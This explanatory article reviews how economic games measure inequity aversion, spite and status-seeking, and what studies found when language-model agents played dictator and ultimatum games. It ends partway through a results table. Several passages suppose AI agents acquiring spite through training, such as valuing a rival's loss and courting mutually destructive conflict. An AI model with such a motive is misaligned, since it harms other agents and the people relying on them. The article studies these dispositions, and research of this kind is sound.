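# Inequity Aversion, Spite and Status-Seeking in Trained AI Agents

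## Preferences about other players' payoffs and how games measure them

A social preference is a preference that depends on other players' payoffs as well as one's own. Examples include turning down money because a stranger would get more and giving away half of a windfall. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024), a review of three decades of experiments, formally defines an individual as having social preferences if their utility function (the rule that assigns higher numbers to outcomes they like better) includes the material payoff of at least one other player. The definition covers both people who pay to help others and people who pay to hurt them.

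A person might give up money to make somebody else poorer for several reasons. Inequity aversion is a willingness to give up some of one's own payoff to reduce the gap between players, whoever is ahead. A relative-standing preference means wanting a larger lead or a smaller deficit, even if that lowers one's own payoff. Spite means valuing another's loss for its own sake, not because it deters anyone or brings a later profit. Status-seeking means valuing rank or the esteem of others apart from any payoff they bring.

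Researchers now put AI agents, most of them built on language models, through the games that economists designed for people. The questions are whether these agents give up payoff out of inequity aversion, spite or status-seeking, and how their choices compare with those of human subjects. Any such preference could come from imitating human text or from training in competition with other agents. The practical worry is that these preferences could lead to conflict. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that an agent that values its rival's loss is less averse to a mutually destructive fight, and finds victory more rewarding, than an agent without that motive.

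### Four games and how a self-interested player plays them

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a recipient, who makes no decision. A dictator who cares only about their own money gives nothing.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum. If the responder accepts, they divide the sum as proposed, and if the responder rejects, neither gets anything. A self-interested responder accepts any positive offer, since rejecting it leaves them with nothing. A self-interested proposer who foresees this offers the smallest amount the rules allow. Experimenters prefer to run both games only once, between anonymous strangers, because otherwise even a selfish player might share, or reject a low offer, to build a reputation.

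In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bid wins. The winner pays their own bid in a first-price auction and the highest losing bid in a second-price auction. The economist William Vickrey, in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, worked out how a bidder who cares only about profit should bid in each format.

The second-price auction is the easier case, because a bidder's own bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays if she does. Suppose the object is worth 10 to her. If she bids 8 and a rival bids 9, she misses a gain of 1. If she bids 13 and the rival bids 12, she wins but pays 12, for a loss of 2. Bidding 10 avoids both mistakes, whatever the others do.

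In a first-price auction, a bidder who bids her full value makes no profit even if she wins. To make a profit she has to shade her bid, meaning bid below her value, which reduces her chance of winning but lowers the price she pays if she does. Vickrey solved the case in which each of N bidders draws a private value uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and tries to maximise expected profit. In equilibrium (where no bidder can gain by changing only her own rule), each bids (N − 1)/N of her value. With two bidders, if the rival always bids half her own value, a bid of b wins whenever the rival's value is below 2b, which happens with probability 2b. A bidder with value v therefore has an expected profit of 2b(v − b), which is largest at b = v/2, so her best reply is also to bid half her value. With five bidders, each bids four-fifths of her value. Vickrey did the derivation for the Dutch auction,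 in which the price falls until somebody stops it, and observed that the first-price sealed auction is the same game in another form.

Overbidding means bidding above these benchmarks. It can be a way to act on spite in a second-price auction, where the highest losing bid sets the price the winner pays, so a losing bidder can raise the winner's price by bidding higher.

### The Fehr-Schmidt utility

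The standard way to turn such choices into numbers comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*. Write x for an agent's own payoff and y for the other player's. The agent's utility is

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

In Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion, an agent's utility is its own payoff minus a penalty proportional to the gap between its payoff and the other player's. The envy parameter, alpha, sets the penalty when the agent is behind, and the guilt parameter, beta, sets it when the agent is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt use equal payoffs as the neutral point, arguing that laboratory subjects arrive as equals and get their roles by chance. With more than two players, the model averages the penalties over all the others.

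Collecting terms shows what the formula implies about the other player's money:

- when behind, U = (1 + α)x − αy
- when ahead, U = (1 − β)x + βy

An agent that is behind puts a weight of −α on the other's payoff, and an agent that is ahead puts a weight of +β on it. In both cases, the weights on the agent's own payoff and the other's add up to one.

The values of α and β can be interpreted in money. An agent that is ahead with β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At β = 1, it would be willing to throw away a dollar to reduce its lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible, so they keep β below 1. They set no upper limit on α. An agent that is behind will pay one dollar if doing so takes at least (1 + α)/α dollars from the other player, which is $2 at α = 1 and $1.25 at α = 4.

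In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), Charness and Rabin call the weight an agent puts on the other's payoff sigma when the agent is behind and rho when it is ahead, so sigma is −α and rho is β. They model retaliation with a third parameter, theta, which lowers both weights when the other player has misbehaved. (The notation in this literature is easy to misread because Fehr and Charness use alpha for the weight itself, so an envious person has a negative alpha in their review and a positive one in Fehr and Schmidt.) Without retaliation, each of the main theories corresponds to a pattern of signs for sigma and rho. Charness and Rabin use "competitive preferences" for relative-standing preferences, "difference aversion" for inequity aversion, and "social-welfare preferences" for a concern for the total payoff combined with extra concern for whoever has less.

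| Preference | α | β | Weight on other's payoff when behind | Weight on other's payoff when ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion | + | + | − | + |
| Relative-standing preference | + | − | − | − |
| Concern for total payoff | − | + | + | + |

*The geometry of distributional preferences and a non-parametric identification approach* (Kerschbamer, 2015) classifies agents by whether they are benevolent, neutral or malevolent towards the other player when they are ahead, and separately when they are behind. This gives nine types, including agents that are malevolent when behind and neutral when ahead.

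Inequity-averse and competitive agents both put negative weight on the payoff of a player who has more than they do. Their preferences differ only when they are ahead, when an inequity-averse agent would like the other player to have more and a competitive agent would like the other player to have less. A game can therefore distinguish them by testing whether an agent that is already ahead will give up some of its own payoff to lower the other player's.

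### Three choices that separate the types

As an example, suppose four agents have the signs in the table and every nonzero parameter has size one half. Each agent makes three choices between two allocations, with its own payoff written first. The first two pairs are among six decisions that subjects faced in *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs*. The third adds a case in which the agent starts ahead. The entries are the utilities of the two options, and each agent chooses the option with the higher utility.

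| Choice | Self-interest | Inequity aversion | Relative standing | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) or (12, 4) | 10 or 12 | 10 or 8 | 10 or 16 | 10 or 8 |
| (10, 10) or (8, 16) | 10 or 8 | 10 or 4 | 10 or 4 | 10 or 12 |
| (10, 6) or (9, 2) | 10 or 9 | 8 or 5.5 | 12 or 12.5 | 8 or 5.5 |

The self-interested agent takes (12, 4) because 12 is more than 10, and it would do so whatever the other player received. The second line identifies the agent that cares about the total, which gives up 2 so that the other player can gain 6, even though this leaves it behind. Only the relative-standing agent takes (9, 2), giving up 1 to increase its lead from 4 to 7.

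Identifying inequity aversion requires two choices. An inequity-averse agent turns down (12, 4), but so does an agent that cares about the total payoff. It also turns down (8, 16), but so does any agent that dislikes falling behind, such as a competitive one. Turning down both distinguishes it from these other agents. Different payoffs would not make one choice enough, because in the linear model, for any single choice an inequity-averse agent makes between two allocations, either a competitive agent or a total-payoff agent would choose the same way.

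The price of harming the other player also matters. If the choice were between (10, 10) and (10, 6), a competitive agent would take the unequal option, but a self-interested agent would be indifferent and might take it by chance. Charging for the harm removes this ambiguity but makes the test less sensitive. By the same arithmetic that gave (1 + α)/α above, an agent that is ahead and has β = −0.5 pays a dollar only if doing so takes at least three from the other player. Fehr and Schmidt give a more extreme example in a footnote. In a group of four, where destroying one unit of another's payoff costs half a unit, a player who is ahead would do so only if β were −3 or lower. An agent that declines to harm others at that price may still have a fairly strong preference for being ahead.

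### What the two bargaining games leave open

The ultimatum game is a good measure of alpha, the envy parameter, because the lowest offer an agent accepts determines alpha. A responder who accepts a share s of a sum of 1 gets utility s − α(1 − 2s), and rejecting gives zero, so the responder rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α). A responder with an alpha of one third rejects anything under 20 per cent, and one with an alpha of 0.75 rejects anything under 30 per cent. The threshold rises with alpha but never reaches one half.

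Beta is harder to measure. In the linear model, a dictator with β above 0.5 passes on half the money and one with β below 0.5 passes on nothing. (People also choose amounts in between, which Fehr and Schmidt would handle by letting guilt grow faster than the gap in payoffs.) The standard game cannot distinguish a β of 0.3 from zero or −0.5, because a dictator with any of these values keeps everything and has no option to take or destroy the recipient's money. Adding the ultimatum game does not remove this ambiguity. An agent that keeps everything as dictator and rejects every offer below a quarter of the money might mildly dislike inequality in both directions, or might only want to earn more than the other player.

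Fehr and Schmidt restrict beta to values of zero or more, although they write that people with a negative beta, who enjoy being ahead, "clearly exist". They do so because such people hardly change the equilibrium of the games in their paper. In the ultimatum game, only alpha affects a responder's decision about a low offer, and a proposer who knows the responder's threshold offers exactly that amount whether beta is zero or negative. The restriction is a fair simplification for a theory of bargaining and markets, but it is poorly suited to detecting competitive agents. An estimate of beta under this restriction cannot be negative, so it will record an agent that enjoys its lead as indifferent to it.

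Charness and Rabin objected that in the games behind the theory of inequity aversion, subjects can destroy money to shrink a gap only when someone has just given them a motive to retaliate. A responder who rejects 2 out of 10 may dislike either the gap or the proposer. Charness and Rabin therefore had subjects choose either 800 for the other player and 200 for themselves, or nothing for both. The payoffs match those of accepting or rejecting a low ultimatum offer, but the other player had made no move that could provoke retaliation. Kerschbamer concludes more generally that preferences over allocations should be measured outside strategic play and in neutral wording.

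Experiments on language models use the same tools and share their weaknesses. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) had models of the GPT-4 generation play the ultimatum game in both roles from a text prompt, gave each prompt to a model 100 times, and fitted alpha and beta to the answers. They first checked that a model could work out what both players would receive. This check matters because a model that gets the subtraction wrong can look envious. They estimated alpha from the offers a model refused as responder and beta from the offers it made as proposer. The beta estimate is less reliable, because a purely selfish proposer who fears rejection also offers more than the minimum.

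### Spite beyond the gap

The types so far are defined by their attitude to their own payoff and to the gap between the players' payoffs. The simplest model of spite adds the other player's payoff to the agent's own with a fixed weight. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews this model alongside the others. For a spiteful agent, the weight is negative whether the agent is ahead or behind, so its utility is U = x − wy, where x is its own payoff, y is the other player's payoff and w is above zero.

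When w is between 0 and 1, a spiteful agent with utility x − wy, where x is its own payoff and y is the other player's, has the same preferences as an agent that cares about relative standing. If each dollar of lead, or of deficit avoided, is worth an extra b to the second agent, its utility is (1 + b)x − by. Dividing by 1 + b gives x − wy with w = b/(1 + b), which is always less than 1. The two agents rank every pair of allocations identically, so no two-player experiment that varies only the payoffs can show whether such an agent wants to lead or wants the other player to do badly.

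They predict different choices when w, the weight an agent puts on the other's loss, exceeds 1. If an agent can lower both payoffs by 5, doing so leaves the gap unchanged and makes the agent 5 poorer, so no concern with the gap, however strong, could make it attractive. An agent with w = 1.5 would still do it, because it loses 5 and values the other's loss at 7.5. Kerschbamer's scheme excludes such agents by assuming that everyone prefers more for both players when the two have equal amounts. That assumption may be reasonable for people in a laboratory, but for an artificial agent it is better to test it.

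The Center on Long-Term Risk uses a wider definition that does not mention money. An agent is spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. This includes vengefulness towards those who have broken a norm and hostility towards a particular group, which may not show up in a choice between payoffs for anonymous strangers. It excludes punishment meant purely to deter. A single observed act of harm in a repeated game is therefore weak evidence of spite, because the harm may raise the agent's own payoff in later rounds.

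### How developers make a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a large language model that chooses actions in a game or task from a text description. Developers build one in stages, and each stage could instil a preference in a different way. They first train a neural network to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, most of it by people. The resulting base model continues a story about a mean offer in the way such stories tend to continue, which often involves someone taking offence. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or agent. Developers may train it to predict demonstrations, which are sample answers by people or other models and are much narrower in range and better behaved than the original text. They may collect judgements about which of two answers is better, fit a scoring model to those judgements, and adjust the language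 model so that its answers score higher. They may also reward it for results that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests. These rewards need not involve another player, but in self-play the agent plays against copies of itself, and training strengthens whatever raised its score. If the score is the agent's own payoff, harming the opponent helps only when it raises that payoff, but if the score is winning, the opponent's loss counts directly. The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes four routes by which training might produce spite, including imitation of vengeful human behaviour and selection on relative performance. An agent that rejects a low offer could thus have learned to do so from what people write, from what raters approved or from what beat its opponents, and the rejection looks the same in each case. One way to find out which is to compare a base model with its post-trained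 version, or agents trained on their own payoff with agents trained to win.

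## Giving when ahead: dictator games

A dictator starts with all the money, so any gift up to half reduces the dictator's own lead. Economists call a willingness to pay for that reduction advantageous inequity aversion, and the guilt parameter, beta, measures it. Suppose the sum is 1 and the dictator passes on a share s of no more than half. The dictator keeps 1 − s and leads by 1 − 2s, so

U = (1 − s) − β(1 − 2s) = (1 − β) + (2β − 1)s

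Each dollar given costs the dictator one dollar and shrinks their lead by two, until the split is equal. Giving more than that only puts the dictator behind. The linear model therefore predicts that the dictator gives exactly half when β is above 0.5 and nothing when β is below 0.5.

Human giving is more spread out. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of 616 laboratory experiments found an average gift of 28.3 per cent, and *Playing with words* (2021) cites a pooled analysis of more than 3,500 online decisions with an average of 30.8 per cent. About a third of dictators give nothing, about a fifth split equally, and most of the others give something in between. If guilt grows faster than the gap, say as c(1 − 2s)², the best share to give is ½ − 1/(8c) whenever c is above a quarter, so a dictator with c = ½ gives 25 per cent. This share is always below one half, so guilt of this form cannot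 explain equal splits.

### What happens when dictators can take

John List and Nicholas Bardsley each ran dictator games in which the dictator could also take money from the recipient. In List's simplest version, which Capraro and colleagues describe, the dictator could take one dollar, and this option reduced giving. *The power of moral words* (2019) lists other papers with the same result. Engel's meta-analysis found no significant effect of a taking option. Zhang and Ortmann reanalysed it and found a significant and sizeable effect, according to the *Dictator games* entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications.

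This is awkward for inequity aversion. A dictator who prefers giving $2 to giving nothing, because she dislikes her lead, should like taking even less, since taking widens the lead. The new option should leave her choice alone and tempt only people who were giving nothing. A social norm explains the drop more easily: once taking is possible, giving nothing already looks fairly decent. (A taking option does not help to measure a low beta either. By the arithmetic above, everyone with β below 0.5 takes as much as the rules allow, whether they feel mild guilt or enjoy being ahead.)

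Other experiments also support the view that norms drive giving. Capraro and colleagues cite work by Lazear, Malmendier and Weber in which some people who shared when they had to play chose to skip the game and take the full sum when they could. In *The power of moral words*, dictators chose between the same payoffs under instructions that differed in a single word. They were most likely to choose the option that was better for the other player when the selfish one was called "steal", and least likely when the instructions used "boost".

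There is little doubt that the norm is an equal split. Brañas-Garza (2009), in *Expected Behavior in the Dictator Game*, paid people in Baja California for accurate guesses, and the recipients' most common guess was an equal split. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) collected ratings of how appropriate each division of ten units would be. The estimates rise from −0.75 for giving nothing to 0.78 for giving five, then fall to 0.37 for giving seven.

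### Language models as dictators

Early studies found that language models mostly split the money close to evenly. Mei and colleagues (2024) used a minimal prompt, reproduced in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), in which the model decides how to divide $100 with another player, who receives the result. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a similar task to a small Llama model, which gave away 46.4 per cent on average. They describe this as close to Mei and colleagues' result. Models also overestimate people's generosity. In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023), GPT-4 correctly predicted that fewer people would give when they could also take. But it predicted an average gift of 0.176 in that game, while the actual average was −0.167,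 meaning that people took more than they gave.

In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They worried that a model might simply give the answer that looks good, and they think Brookins and DeBacker (2023) paid less attention to this possibility in their work on earlier models. They first ran a check in which the other player chooses which of the two portions to take, so a selfish divider should also split evenly. The eight models they report for this check offered close to half. In the dictator game itself, most models still gave close to half, and the size of the pot made almost no difference.

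The wording of the prompt made a large difference to how much some models gave. One prompt asked the model to advise "Player A", another asked it to divide the money with the user, and a third asked it to play as Player A against Player B. The table shows the percentage of the money passed on, calculated from Cook and colleagues' regressions.

| Model | Advising Player A | Dividing with the user | Playing as Player A |
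|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53.3 | 50.9 | 54.0 |
| Phi 4 | 52.3 | 53.9 | 44.9 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 43.6 | 48.5 | 48.6 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34.5 | 34.2 | 46.6 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 29.8 | 36.1 | 44.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 5.7 | 29.2 | 51.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.5 | 19.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.1 | 46.4 | 44.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.8 | 15.9 | 43.7 |
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cook and colleagues attribute the low figures for advice to the role. But the advice prompt also included a reminder that Player A wants the most points possible, and a simpler explanation may be that Mistral Small and Llama 4 Scout were following that goal.

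Cook and colleagues then estimated Fehr-Schmidt parameters, allowing for random noise in each choice. Their estimates of beta, converted from logarithms and relabelled to match Fehr and Schmidt's notation, are between about 1.5 and 3.7 for eight models and 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick. They could not estimate beta for Gemma 3 because its answers never varied. They cite human values of about 0.42 and 0.49 for the two parameters, and conclude that most models are more averse to inequality than people are.

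The sizes of these estimates mean little, though. Divisions of a fixed sum show only how quickly offers become rarer as they move away from one half in each direction. In this model, those two rates are (2β − 1)/λ below half and (1 + 2α)/λ above it, where λ is the amount of noise. They are not enough to determine all three parameters. For Phi 4, the estimates are β = 1.48 and α = 1.82, but the model predicts exactly the same choices with half the noise, β = 0.99 and α = 0.66. The data support a β above 0.5 in those eight models, but not any particular value.

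*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated a beta of 0.542 for a model in Google's Gemma family, based on ultimatum games, where fear of rejection can be mistaken for guilt. A dictator with that beta should give half, but Gemma 3 gave nothing when Cook and colleagues tested it as a dictator.

### Larger stakes and a comparison with bargaining

In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) asked ten models to divide sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees, both as dictators and as ultimatum proposers. They adapted the instructions from an experiment by Andersen and colleagues in Northeast India, and queried each model 150 times for each combination of game, stake and starting wealth. The averages below are percentages and weight the five stakes equally.

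| Model | Dictator gift | Range across stakes | Ultimatum offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 49 | 48–50 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 46 | 43–48 | 35 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 41 | 20–50 | 37 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35 | 25–47 | 5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 34 | 13–47 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 | 13–34 | 37 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15 | 6–21 | 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7 | 0.5–14 | 2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 3 | 0–10 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0–0.1 | 4 |

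(The names are those that Polachek and colleagues use. The identifiers in their appendix suggest that "Opus 4.1" was Claude Opus 4.5 and "GPT-5.1" was GPT-5.)

Only five of the ten models offered more as proposers, who risk rejection, than they gave as dictators. Polachek and colleagues conclude that the other five do not grasp the difference between the games. No fixed beta fits GPT-4's choices. It gave half as a dictator, which implies a beta of at least 0.5. A player with that beta would also be willing to offer half as a proposer, but GPT-4 offered 22 per cent. The instructions may explain part of the gap. Both prompts include the reasoning that the smallest offer leaves the proposer with the most money, but the ultimatum prompt gives it at greater length.

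The effect of the stakes is just as hard to reconcile with a stable preference. In the linear model, multiplying every payoff by ten multiplies utility by ten, so the share given should stay the same. Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half in all 300 trials at 20 rupees, exactly a fifth in all 300 at 2,000, and exactly half at 200,000. GPT-5.1 gave 46, 13 and 47 per cent at the same stakes. Greed that increases with the stakes would not explain these results either, because both models gave about half at the largest sum.

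These figures can't be compared directly with human ones, because Andersen and colleagues ran only the ultimatum game. Their proposers offered 19 per cent on average, under instructions written to produce low offers. Any gap between the models' dictator gifts and Engel's 28.3 per cent could therefore reflect different instructions as well as differences between people and models.

### Giving after extended reasoning

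Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four such models with counterparts that answer directly, running each model 100 times. The reasoning model gave less in every pair.

| Answers directly | Share given (%) | Reasons at length | Share given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6 | o1 | 42.0 |
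| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8 | DeepSeek-R1 | 27.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | The same, with extended thinking | 32.1 |

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed in different ways, which the averages do not show. o1 gave nothing in 16 per cent of trials, and its mean and standard deviation are what equal splits in all the others would produce. The linear model predicts this half-or-nothing pattern if beta is above 0.5 in some trials and below it in others. R1's gifts clustered around 28 per cent, which no value of beta in the linear model predicts. R1 is also the model that gave almost nothing in the study by Polachek and colleagues, who stated in their prompt that the smallest gift earns the most.

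Most of these pairs differ in their training as well as in how long they reason. The Claude comparison is cleaner because it turns on extended thinking in a single model. Cook and colleagues found a partly similar pattern. The two reasoning versions of Phi 4 gave much less than the original when advising or when dividing with the user, but about the same when playing as Player A.

Li and Shirado directly varied the amount of reasoning in a public goods game, in which four players choose whether to pay into a pot that is doubled and split equally. GPT-4o contributed 96 per cent of the time when it answered at once and 33 per cent after 15 reasoning steps. It wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to "ensure self-interest". The reasoning may therefore have lowered cooperation by adding a goal that the original question didn't specify. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues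 (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, saw something similar in gambles, where reasoning models maximised expected winnings unless told otherwise.

More reasoning does not necessarily make every new model selfish. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and found cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Which company built a model explained more of the variation than whether it was a reasoning model. However, those games were repeated, so cooperating could bring later gains, whereas giving in a dictator game cannot.

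### What changes inside a model when it gives

Zhang and colleagues looked for the internal causes of giving in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features. Only a few features are active at a time, and they often correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers described the model as either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker in otherwise identical prompts. It gave 49.1 per cent when described as generous and 22.1 per cent when described as selfish. They then picked out the 2,048 features, 0.024 per cent of the total, whose activity differed most consistently between the two prompts.

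To test whether these features caused the difference, they kept the generous prompt but replaced the features' activity with values recorded under the selfish prompt. Doing this for 328 features that were more active on multi-step reasoning problems cut giving by 10.3 percentage points. Doing it for features linked to quick associative judgements cut giving by 1.0 point, and doing it for a random group of the remaining candidates cut giving by 0.6 points.

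They also combined the differences into a steering vector, a fixed adjustment to the model's activity, and applied it when the prompt assigned no personality. Applying it in one direction moved gifts towards half, and applying it in the other moved them towards zero. In a trust game, the same vector raised the average investment from 16.4 to 43.2 per cent of the endowment or lowered it to 2.8 per cent, depending on the direction. It barely affected the answers to three numerical puzzles, so it does more than raise or lower whatever number the model gives.

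Zhang and colleagues call this altruism, but one of their results fits fairness better. In the ultimatum game, the "generous" adjustment raised both the offers the model made and the smallest offer it would accept. A responder who cared only about the other player's income would accept lower offers. Guilt does not seem a good description either. Many of the features promoted negative words such as "hate" and "sad", which Zhang and colleagues suggest might reflect avoidance of guilt, but altering the sentiment features had little effect on giving. Giving depended instead on the features tied to strategy, which promoted words such as "split", "equal" and "zero".

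### Dislike of being ahead, a rule of division, or politeness

If models were generous out of politeness to the user, they should give more when the user is the recipient. Phi 4 and Llama 4 Maverick gave the user more than they gave a nameless Player B, but both versions of Mistral Small and both reasoning versions of Phi 4 gave the user less. Models might also be generous out of a habit of giving answers that people approve of, such as equal splits. This is harder to rule out without a comparison with base models.

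The evidence for a learned rule is stronger. Cook and colleagues rewrote the dictator game as a decision about how much to reduce a tenant's rent, with the same payoffs. In two versions, the average share OLMo 2 gave up fell from about half to 22 and 6 per cent, and Phi 4's fell to 16 and 6 per cent. Gemma 3, which gave nothing in the original game, rose to about 13 per cent. A sense of what rent reduction is normal would explain why the models moved in opposite directions, whereas a fixed dislike of being ahead would not. People might well change their behaviour too, since a landlord charging a fair rent has a claim to the money that a dictator lacks.

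The models' stated reasons also suggest recall. Phi 4 defended an offer of 40 per cent by saying that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted", and Gemma 3 defended a tiny one with "I'm betting you'll accept something rather than nothing". Both arguments apply to the ultimatum game. In Cook and colleagues' dictator game, the dictator kept everything if the other player rejected the offer, and so had no reason to worry about acceptance.

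A dictator game with a multiplier could separate a preference for equal payoffs from the rule "hand over half". If the recipient gets m dollars for every dollar the dictator gives up, payoffs are equal when the dictator gives up a share 1/(1 + m), which is 20 per cent if m is 4 and 80 per cent if m is a quarter. In the linear model, an agent gives up that share if its beta is above 1/(1 + m) and otherwise gives nothing. An agent with a beta of 0.6 would therefore give up 20 per cent in the first game and nothing in the second, whereas an agent following the rule would give up 50 per cent in both. Zhang and colleagues ran games with these two multipliers to see whether their steering vector still worked, and it did. Running the same games without steering would show whether a model is equalising payoffs or following the rule.

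## Rejecting when behind: ultimatum games

A responder who rejects a low offer in an ultimatum game gives up money to remove the gap between herself and the proposer. Economists call a willingness to pay that price disadvantageous inequity aversion. In the Fehr-Schmidt model it depends on the envy parameter, alpha, and the responder refuses any share below

α/(1 + 2α)

Fehr and Schmidt chose a spread of alphas to reproduce the results of earlier ultimatum experiments. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) lists the four values, and the formula gives a rejection threshold for each.

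| α | Share of people (%) | Refuses offers below (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 25 |
| 1 | 30 | 33 |
| 4 | 10 | 44 |

In this population, 70 per cent of responders refuse an offer of two-tenths of the total, 40 per cent refuse three-tenths, 10 per cent refuse four-tenths, and none refuse half.

Refusals like these make generous offers profitable, even for a proposer who cares only about money. Suppose she has $100 to divide and knows the distribution. If she offers $25, she keeps $75 six times out of ten, for an average of $45. If she offers a third, she keeps $67 nine times out of ten, for an average of $60. Everyone would accept $44.44, but that would leave her with only about $56, so she offers a third.

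### What people offer and refuse

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze ran the first ultimatum experiment in 1982, with sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Proposers offered 36.7 per cent on average, and one responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers, starting with that one. The average offer was 40 per cent, and responders rejected 16 per cent of offers. Average offers in individual studies ranged from 26 per cent among Machiguenga men in Peru to 51 per cent in a small Japanese sample.

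Most rejected offers are low. In their summary of the literature, Polachek and colleagues report that responders often refuse offers below 20 per cent of the sum. In some studies the responder accepts or rejects an actual offer, while in others she states in advance the lowest offer she would take, which economists call the strategy method. Oosterbeek and colleagues found rejection rates about 13 percentage points higher with the strategy method. A language model that states a minimum share should therefore be compared with people who did the same.

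The linear model predicts that the size of the sum makes no difference. People respond to it, but weakly. In the pooled data, offers were less than 6 percentage points lower for the largest sum than for the smallest, though the largest was roughly 5,000 times as big relative to local incomes. Responders also rejected less when more money was at stake. Raising the average sum by 48 per cent, from about $37 to $55, reduced rejections as much as raising the offer by one percentage point. For a responder offered 30 per cent, the larger sum adds about $5, while the extra percentage point adds 37 cents. Responders evidently care far more about their share than about the dollars, as a model of envy would predict.

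Andersen and colleagues' experiment in Northeast India, whose instructions Polachek and colleagues reused, tested much higher stakes. Its 916 participants divided sums worth between 1.6 and 1,600 hours of local wages. As the stakes rose, proposers offered smaller shares and responders became less likely to reject low offers. Polachek and colleagues cite Larney and co-workers' warning that the sample was fairly small for detecting such effects.

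### Envy or retaliation

As Charness and Rabin pointed out, a responder may reject a low offer to retaliate against the proposer. If she does, her rejection threshold overstates how much she dislikes being behind. Experimenters can separate the two motives by keeping the payoffs the same and changing how the offer came about.

In *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, Blount (1995) had a computer draw some of the offers in an ultimatum game at random. Responders accepted unequal offers more often from the computer than from a person who stood to gain. The same offer leaves the responder just as far behind in both cases, but nobody is at fault when it is drawn at random.

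In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003), Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher kept the human proposer, who could either keep 8 and offer 2 or choose one other division, and varied that other division. When the alternative was an equal split, 44 per cent of responders rejected the offer of 2. When the alternative was to keep 2 and offer 8, 27 per cent did. The rate was 18 per cent when both options were the same, which left the proposer no real choice, and 9 per cent when the alternative was to offer nothing. A fixed alpha predicts the same rejection rate in all four versions. Since 18 per cent rejected an offer the proposer could not avoid, some people do seem to dislike the gap itself, but more than half of the rejections in the equal-split version depended on the proposer having passed over a fairer division.

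Economists have added this motive to the Fehr-Schmidt utility. In a version that Nunnari and Pozzi describe, the penalty for being behind is α + l, where l depends on the other player's intentions. The sum replaces α in the threshold formula, so a responder's threshold can't separate the two terms. A responder who refuses anything below 25 per cent has α + l = 0.5, which could be all envy, all resentment or any mixture. Consistent with this, Nunnari and Pozzi found that estimates of α from strategic games are larger than estimates from choices that one person makes alone.

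Unlike Blount's random computer, an AI opponent does not seem to remove people's motive to retaliate. Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024), in *Ultimatum bargaining*, found that subjects generally treated algorithmic and human opponents alike, whether the algorithm mimicked people or maximised its gains. They were more willing to forgo money when the algorithm's earnings went to a human. An algorithm that picks an offer, unlike a random draw, may look enough like somebody making a choice to provoke retaliation.

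### Six language models in both roles

*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) tested six language models as both proposer and responder. Five were open-weight models that ran on a laptop, and the sixth was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The sums were $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The models played for themselves in half of the prompts and advised a person in the other half. The opponent was either another AI model or a human. Araujo and Uhlig ran every combination at least 50 times, each time in a fresh conversation, and discarded answers that were incomplete or did not add up. As responders, the models named the lowest share they would accept, as in the strategy method. The models had to give a reason before each number.

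The table shows the average offer and the average minimum, with the alpha that the threshold formula assigns to that minimum.

| Model | Mean offer (%) | Lowest acceptable share (%) | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | 0.2 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | 11.8 | 0.15 |
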